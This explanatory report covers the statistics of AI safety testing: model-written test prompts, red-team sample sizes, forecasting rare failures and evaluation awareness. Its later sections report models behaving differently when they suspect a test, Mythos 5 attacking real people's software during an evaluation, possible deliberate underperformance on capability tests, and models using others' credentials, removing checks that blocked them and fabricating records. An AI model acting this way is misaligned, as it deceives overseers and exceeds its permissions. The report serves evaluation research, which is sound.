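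Repeating a question adds least when a model behaves the same way every time. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) equalled its pass^3 (the share solved all three times), so it solved each task either every time or never. The paper also reports that failures recurred on another group, where 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. But an agent can have a pass^3 of zero and still solve some tasks twice in three attempts. Only pass@3 or the number of successes on each task can show whether it failed every time.

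A sensible plan for safety tests is to collect one answer to each of many prompts, then repeat the prompts that produced a failure and a random sample of those that looked safe. Repeating the failed prompts shows whether the model fails on them always or only sometimes. The random sample gives an estimate of how many occasional failures the first pass missed.

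## Test questions written by language models

A language model that writes test prompts may reuse a few scenarios, so that even a long test covers few situations. Models similarly repeat a few answers when asked for random numbers or the names of trees.

### From a description to a score

In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on traits such as a desire for power. People wrote roughly a third, and language models wrote the rest. A 2024 forum post, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, compared the two parts. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. According to the post, this category had an inverted answer key, and if that error affected the comparison, the 88% should be 12%. But the gap averaged 23 points across all 16 categories. The gap shrank to 2 or 3 points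 when newer models rewrote the questions, but only after the researchers supplied topics taken from the human-written ones.

A grading model rated the original model-written questions higher in quality than the human-written ones, 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2. Because these ratings apply to single questions, they can't show which topics a set leaves out.

Newer tools write and run whole conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that works in four stages. First, a model reads a description of a behaviour, along with any example conversations, and writes an account of what to look for. Second, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. Third, a model plays the user and any software tools, and tries to bring out the behaviour. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation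 from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including resistance to being shut down, and used Claude Opus 4.1 to write three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Results mostly varied little between the three sets, but the sets could all have the same gaps because the same model wrote them.

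The researchers also gave ten models instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. In the tenth case, the ordinary model already had the habit. Most of these habits were broad, so the experiment doesn't show whether Bloom would find a fault that appears in only one setting.

Users can choose how many of Bloom's scenarios are distinct. With the "diversity" parameter at 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. Suppose a fault appears only in a setting that the model writing the scenarios picks 5% of the time, and that variations keep the original's setting. A set with ten distinct scenarios would miss that setting 60% of the time, compared with 8% for a set with 50.

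Some researchers generate a set of questions once and reuse it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote 36 usable scenarios about self-preservation, and every model in the study was tested on the same 36. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but any gap in the scenarios affects all the results.

### How the writer changes the result

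Gupta and colleagues studied how much the choice of writer matters by having four models each write 100 questions to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. GPT-5's questions were nearly all politically neutral, and Grok's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. None of the four wrote many questions about culture, the third type that the researchers counted, and changing the examples, the reasoning effort or the access to web search didn't fix this. A tester who compared several writers would therefore have noticed their political differences but not the shortage of questions about culture.

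The information a writer receives can also change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a related tool that explores a model's behaviour more freely, to look for reward hacking in coding agents. The study ran 20 conversations for nearly every combination of writer, tested model and supporting material. For one pair of writer and tested model, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 when the writer received a real codebase for inspiration. For another pair, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the writer received records of the tested model's behaviour on a reward-hacking benchmark. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase. The supporting material showed no consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure).

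If a language model favours typical scenarios when it writes test questions, the tests can miss a common fault. Suppose a setting makes up 10% of real use but only 0.5% of generated tests, and the model being tested fails 30% of the time in that setting and never elsewhere. Its failure rate in real use is 3%, but each generated test has only a 0.15% chance of revealing a failure. A set of 200 generated tests would miss the fault 74% of the time (0.9985^200), compared with 0.2% for 200 representative tests (0.97^200). If all 200 generated tests passed, the usual formula would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%, which is half the true rate.

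A 95% chance of finding the fault takes about 2,000 generated questions, compared with about 100 representative ones. Even a million generated questions would give a failure rate of 0.15%, when the rate in real use is 3%. The generated test could also rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that fails 1% of the time in every setting would fail a third as often as the first in real use, but almost seven times as often on the generated test.

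### Exam answers and people in coats

Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical exam questions each, in separate requests, and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A, B, C and D. All six put between 65% and 82% of the correct answers at B or C. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% at C, so a model taking its test could get more than half of the questions right by always answering C, without any medical knowledge. GPT-4o put only 5.5% at D, so a model that tends to avoid D would lose few marks on its test. Software can fix this by shuffling the options after the model has written them.

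In the second task, each model wrote 1,000 prompts for an image generator, again in separate requests. Every prompt described a person in a coat. The instructions gave target shares for gender and ethnicity from US census figures, and asked for equal numbers of seven coat colours:

| Share of prompts | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
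| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Other ethnicity | 3.4% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green coats | 14.3% | 54% | 28% | 28% | 96% | 55% | 29% |

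Only one model described clearly too many white people, the largest group, while four described far too many Asian people. About 34 of each model's prompts should have described someone of another ethnicity, the smallest category, but no model wrote more than three such prompts. A tester who used GPT-4o's prompts to check an image generator for stereotypes would learn nothing about how it depicts Hispanic people.

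Asking for many prompts in one reply might have reduced these errors, as it did for the weighted coin. But these models had exact targets to follow, which models writing safety scenarios usually lack.

### Few measurements of variety

Researchers seldom measure how varied generated tests are. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined six methods of generating data for AI agents. Only one reported a measure of diversity, and none fully checked whether its output matched a reference distribution.

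The few direct measurements give mixed results. In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026), tests that a language model wrote unaided for a smart-home system left out 20% of the functions that matter for safety. *RACC* (2026) notes that many model-written sets of harmful prompts contain a lot of redundancy, and *SafetyFlow* (2025) reports that enlarging a safety benchmark can also add redundancy.

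Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, found more geographic variety in model-written prompts than in human-written ones. They studied innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures. A set of 1,000 human-written prompts mentioned 58 places. Model-written sets of about the same size mentioned 186 places when the models rewrote human prompts and 130 when they worked only from a list of attack strategies. Combining human prompts with the strategies produced 535 places, but that set had about 28 times as many prompts.

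The prompt set with 535 places covered more places than the human prompts but didn't produce more failures. The broadest filter, which also covers violence and hate, flagged 12% of the images from that set and 18% of those from the human prompts. Changing the city in a prompt adds a place to the count even if the prompt still tests for the same fault.

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) had models write harmful comments in the character of different people. These comments varied more in meaning than those in most of the eight existing datasets used for comparison. Some of those datasets cover a single subject, such as hatred related to COVID-19, so a general set should vary more. One of the paper's two measures of variety was the area that the comments span, which a few unusual comments can make large even if nearly all the others are alike.

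These studies count places, functions or duplicates, or they measure spread. They don't show how much the mix of situations in a generated test differs from the mix in real use.

### Quotas, representative samples and search

A tester can use software to enforce a quota for each type of situation, so that the model only fills in the details. In the example above, ten tests in the neglected setting would reduce the chance of missing the fault from 74% to 3% (0.7^10). *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) has a model write 960 agent scenarios across 16 types of risk. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) generates 30 emotional-support scenarios per topic and tells the writer that no two may share both the user's occupation and cultural background. Verbalized sampling could add variety within each quota.

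Quotas balance only the attributes they cover. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 simulated users, split almost evenly among four attitudes to AI (pragmatic, sceptical, enthusiastic and naive) and nearly balanced by gender. The simulated users are still younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and too many are students or technology workers. A fault that mainly affects older users with little technical experience could therefore go unnoticed.

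In March 2026, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, proposed choosing scenarios according to how common they are in real use and how much harm a failure would do. If m(a, s) is the result of agent a in scenario s, the estimate of its performance is the weighted average

Σ w(s) · m(a, s) / Σ w(s)

Qi and colleagues note that this estimates average performance in real use when the weights w(s) are proportional to how common each scenario is. That holds if each type of scenario appears equally often in the test. Otherwise each type's weight has to be its share of real use divided by its share of the test, or types common in both will count too much. No weight can correct for a type the test leaves out, because there is no result to multiply.

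The mix of scenarios can change a score a lot. In Qi and colleagues' test of 100 synthetic scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B passed all 60 that concerned reliability, robustness and operation, but only 8 of the 40 that concerned safety and social harm. Its overall pass rate was 68%. If situations like those 40 made up 5% of real use, the rate would be 96%. Qi and colleagues didn't have data on how common each kind of situation is in real use, and they name using deployment logs as the next step. Their experiments show that the scenarios can reveal differences between models, but don't test the representative sampling itself.

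A third approach is to search for variety directly. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) started with programs that write descriptions of simulated people. Over 500 rounds, a language model rewrote the programs, and the search kept those whose simulated people gave the most varied answers to questionnaires. The researchers then compared 100 simulated people from the best program with 1,000 real people on a personality test that the search had not used. The simulated people covered 62.9% of the range of real answers. A program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when instructed to maximise diversity covered 54.1%, and a set of profiles based on US population statistics covered 51.5%.

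The search also brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one, even though it rewarded only variety. Paglieri and colleagues argue that once a simulated population covers the full range, a researcher can resample it to match any real population. But resampling can't add kinds of people that the simulated population lacks, and the best program still missed more than a third of the range.

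### Finding a fault and estimating its frequency

A safety tester may not want a representative test at all. If a dangerous request makes up one in a million conversations, a representative test will almost never include it, so it makes sense to include far more dangerous requests than users send. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of tests that fail is then no guide to how often users will see a failure. The earlier example, with a model that fails 30% of the time in one setting, shows the difference:

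| Share of the 200 tests in the risky setting | Chance of missing the fault | Expected failure rate in the test | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 0.15% | 3% |
| 10%, as in real use | 0.2% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | practically zero | 15% | 3% |

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) judges its method by the number and variety of distinct failures it finds, which suits a search for faults. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for finding a behaviour and Bloom for measuring how widespread it is. But Bloom also tries to provoke the behaviour, so its elicitation rate measures how often a model shows the behaviour in scenarios designed to produce it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows the true frequency to compare this rate with.

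Elicitation rates are more useful for comparing models, although their ranking can depend on the settings. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much reasoning the test-writing model did, the rankings of models by bias towards themselves agreed only weakly (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased under nearly all the settings they tried.

One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester keeps the results for each setting separate. If 100 of the 200 tests are in the risky setting, the tester would expect about 30 failures there and none elsewhere. Multiplying that 30% failure rate by the setting's 10% share of real use gives the correct overall rate of 3%. The extra risky cases also make this estimate more precise, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for 200 representative tests. The tests within the setting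 must still resemble real use, because a writer that chose only the hardest cases would push the measured failure rate above 30%.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) combines real users' questions, prompts that experts wrote to probe known weaknesses, and generated prompts that fill the remaining gaps. Pooling all three into one failure rate would mix ordinary use with deliberate attacks. To estimate how often the model fails in real use, the tester needs data on how common each kind of prompt is, such as a sample of real conversations.

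## Estimating behaviours too rare for a test suite

If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day will fail about 100 times a day. A test suite with a few hundred prompts will almost certainly miss the failure. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates by replaying large numbers of real conversations, extrapolating from smaller samples, and steering their samples towards the failure.

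### Replaying real conversations

Companies that run chatbots have a sample of real conversations that other testers lack. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and deleted everything after each message. A newer model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the share of replies with each fault to forecast how common that fault would be after release, then compared the forecasts with the rates the same graders found in the newer model's real conversations.

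The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the latest of these models, before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release.

The main comparison is with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts, which is little better than chance. This comparison covers only banned content, since Challenging Prompts doesn't test for the other faults. Across all the tracked faults, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

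The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Developers would most like to know about the faults that change, but they can't tell beforehand which those will be.

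The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

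Coding agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time when the simulating model could consult the original session, the matching version of the code and a database of past responses, and 11.6% of the time when it had none of these.

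Outside testers can't see OpenAI's records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of those conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

Deployment simulation still relies on counting failures, so it can miss very rare ones. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their true share. The same method made the estimate more precise in the example with 100 extra risky tests.

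That correction doesn't help with requests that past users couldn't make. If a new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, none of the old conversations includes a payment. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would handle such a change. Their sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone planning to misuse the model might well prefer a temporary chat, which would make the missing conversations riskier than the rest.

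### What a few hundred prompts can show

Most testers have far fewer prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. (Red-teaming means attacking a model in order to find its faults.) The chance that a model gets through a test without a single failure depends on its true failure rate and the number of independent prompts:

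| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts, about 300, to show that a failure rate is below 1%.

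Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. If a new model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the eight suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. (Not all eight suites measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts, for instance, are safe requests that a model should answer, so they measure excessive refusal.)

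Kaur also calculates how far a result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model fails either at rate p or at half that rate. After n clean trials, the odds that it has the higher rate shrink by a factor of

[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n

Suppose a tester thinks a behaviour is equally likely to have a rate of 1% or 0.5%, and it doesn't appear on any of 520 prompts. The tester should now be 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would raise confidence in the lower rate only to 56%.

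A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail on about five of 520 prompts, so if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, seeing only one failure favours 0.5%, with 87% confidence. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, and confidence in the lower rate is 39%.

These calculations treat prompts as independent, which overstates the evidence from most suites because their writers often reuse templates. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 that share a template, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much evidence as about 150 independent prompts.

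The calculations also apply only to prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack suite with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is expected, since most users aren't attacking the model, and it doesn't show how well the suites match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without some assumption about how the suite's prompts relate to those in real use, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use.

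Skilled attackers can supply much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts when failures occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But a campaign of 100 linked attempts counts as one trial. A campaign that nearly always succeeds against unsafe models provides little evidence if it succeeds almost as often against safe ones, so testers need to know both success rates.

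### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test records only whether each answer was harmful, so it loses information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour. One query might get a harmful answer once in 10 million attempts and another once in 300,000. Both would look safe in an ordinary test, but a tester who can calculate these probabilities can see how quickly the risk rises among the worst queries.

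Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln p(n) = C · n^(−k)

To find C and k, the researchers score each of the ten riskiest queries in a test as −ln(−ln p), then fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Solving the line's equation for p gives the power law above. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and this line describes one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

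For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that −ln p falls by a fifth each time n grows tenfold:

| One query in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer per attempt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.0 | 1 in 8.9 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 360,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 1 in 28,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 8.2 | 1 in 3,600 | forecast |

Under the formula, −ln p shrinks towards zero as n grows, so p approaches 1 and some query must eventually work almost every time. This need not be true of every model.

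Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer to each query, which takes a single pass through the network. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

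The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

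A real attacker would accept any useful answer, so the researchers also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word such as "bleach". The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the riskiest query would work more than half the time. These probabilities were much larger to begin with, which leaves less room for huge errors.

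Danger can also come from many queries that are each low-risk. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 queries.

### A separate mode beyond the fitted tail

Extrapolation works if the riskiest queries in the test are milder versions of the riskiest queries in real use. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that gets a harmful answer half the time, and all the other queries follow the table above. A test of 1,000 random queries misses the trick 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000). When it does, the ten riskiest queries in the test all come from the other queries, so the fitted line doesn't account for the trick.

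For 100,000 queries, the forecast worst case would be 1 in 3,600. The true worst case would be 1 in 2, about 1,800 times higher, because about ten of those queries would use the trick. The ten measured points would still fit the line well, because the main group does follow it, so the fit would not reveal the error.

Extreme value theory still holds in this example, but it applies to sufficiently large samples, and 1,000 queries are too few for the trick to appear. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, but a tester can't tell from the ten scores whether it is. Having a 95% chance of including the trick takes about 30,000 random queries. A tester who ran that many would probably find the trick directly and have little need for the forecast.

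The experiments by Jones and colleagues may also have had fewer hidden modes than real use does. For each substance, all 100,000 queries came from one model answering one instruction, and models given the same instruction many times tend to repeat themselves. Users are more varied, and determined attackers change their approach when something fails. Jones and colleagues studied the effect of more queries of the same kind and left changes in the kind of query to later work.

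### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another approach is to deliberately search for severe cases while tracking how rare they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RARETRAP. Using only the model's answers, it estimates a tail probability, the probability that a behaviour is at least as severe as a stated threshold. The paper applies the method to answers that repeat themselves and answers that run on far too long, which waste computing power.

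RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes small random changes to those prompts and accepts a change only if the new answer is at least as long as the shortest of the original 100 answers. After 900 more runs, it again has 1,000 prompts, which approximate a random sample of all prompts whose answers are at least that long. It keeps the 100 with the longest answers and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the sample passes the final threshold.

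For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the final threshold was 6,000 tokens. A tenth of the first answers had at least 492 tokens. Among prompts that passed that mark, a tenth reached 1,022, and a tenth of those reached 2,243. Of the last 1,000 prompts, 233 reached 6,000. The probability of an answer with 6,000 tokens or more is therefore about

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

or 1 in 4,300. Each factor is large enough to measure with 1,000 prompts, although their product isn't. The whole estimate took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with 3,700 runs would have produced 0.9 such answers on average, and none at all 42% of the time.

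The saving grows as events get rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability adds about 900 runs for RARETRAP but multiplies the runs needed for plain sampling by ten. Kaur's limits on what a feasible test can show assume independent trials, and Kaur says they would change for a search whose required number of runs grows more slowly than under plain sampling. RARETRAP may be such a search when the behaviour varies by degree. Eshra and colleagues could check it against plain sampling in four settings, and in those the average of five repeats of the method agreed with the direct estimate. They have not checked it on much rarer events.

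Some of the results show a minority mode. When an Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B, received prompts from the same source as Claude's, its typical answer had fewer than 400 tokens. About 10% of its answers passed 637 tokens and 1% passed 1,267, but 0.93% passed 20,000. So 93% of the answers that passed 1,267 tokens also passed 20,000.

RARETRAP had an advantage in that case, because about nine of the first 1,000 prompts would already have set off a runaway answer. If only one prompt in 10,000 did so, the first sample would usually contain none, as in the extrapolation example. The method could then reach the runaway answers only by making small changes to prompts whose answers were fairly long. If those prompts had nothing in common with the ones that set off runaway answers, it would keep searching among the wrong prompts and report a probability that was too low.

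The estimate also depends on where the prompts come from. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a surrogate language model. The resulting distribution of prompts is exact and repeatable, but it differs from that of the prompts users type. Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in reply to each of its 200 prompts, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the first prompts with a safety filter.

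The result can depend heavily on the surrogate. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B produced an extremely repetitive answer was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Both figures are correct, but for different populations of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use. They are better suited to comparing models. With the same surrogate and a threshold of 20,000 tokens, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

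### Borrowing a less safe version of the model

Many dangerous behaviours have no useful degrees of severity, since a model either refuses or complies. Another method from 2026 handles these behaviours by using a second version of the same model that no longer tends to refuse. At each word, the method mixes the scores that the two versions give to every possible next word. A mixture weighted towards the second version complies often, so a few hundred answers are enough to measure its compliance rate. The tester then repeats the measurement while increasing the original model's weight, and extrapolates to the rate for the original alone.

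In tests on Qwen3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the share of the safe version rose. For example, if a mixture complies with a request 10% of the time at a 50% share, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 70%, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million for the safe version alone. The researchers used the method to find which harmful requests the model would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts, among those it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method did this as well as plain sampling but needed up to 30 times fewer answers.

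Unlike RARETRAP, which looks across many prompts, this method normally studies one prompt at a time, so it won't find a prompt that nobody has thought of. It can also miss a mode within the answers to a single prompt. Suppose the safe version reveals a recipe as a plain list once in a million attempts and hides it in a poem 20 times in a million, while the unsafe version always writes the list. Mixing in the unsafe version makes the lists more common but not the poems. The line would then give an estimate of one in a million, when the true rate is 21 in a million.

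### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, can make that assumption false. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

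A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but if it does, the effect could be large. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 0.8% of tests and 19% of real conversations. With 100,000 test prompts, a tester could estimate the 0.8% rate to within about 0.06 percentage points, but the rate in real conversations would still be about 24 times higher. If the model recognised every test, it would never misbehave in one, however many the tester ran.

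An audit by Anthropic comes closer to measuring whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal state reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2 under test. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

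In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the tests than in matched coding sessions with real users. It also reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real sessions.

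The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to affect their results more than suspicion alone. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they classified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The test therefore probably exaggerated a kind of failure that is less common in real use. The test cases only roughly matched real sessions, and six models is a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare them.

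A model's misbehaviour can be harmful even when the model believes it is in a test. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

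A tester could try to avoid the problem by counting only the tests in which the model suspected nothing. In the earlier example, 1,000 tests would include about 40 such tests, with about eight failures, which gives the correct rate of 20%. But this works only if the tester can tell when the model is suspicious, and if the unsuspicious cases resemble real use in other ways.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is easiest to detect when the model writes it down, and newer models can do more without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also thinks its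 models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the test would then miss a skill the model has.

The other remedy is to make tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test. Its answer was yes for at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each ordinary test suite they tried, but for only 5.4% of real conversations. The model reasoned about its own oversight in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On these two measures and a third, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

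That advantage may not last. In its December account, OpenAI says that models can recognise deployment simulations, as they can other tests, because a simulated tool may respond inconsistently. Newer models are better at noticing these inconsistencies, so GPT-5.2's successors may recognise a simulation that it did not. This also weakens the evidence from attack campaigns. Kaur recommends measuring a campaign's success rate on a model known to be unsafe, but if that model doesn't recognise the test and the new one does, a failed attack is weaker evidence about the new model than the calculation suggests.

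OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and invented replacement records without telling the user.

A developer can check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use by running the same graders on both after release, as Williams and colleagues did. By then, users have already encountered any failures the tests missed.
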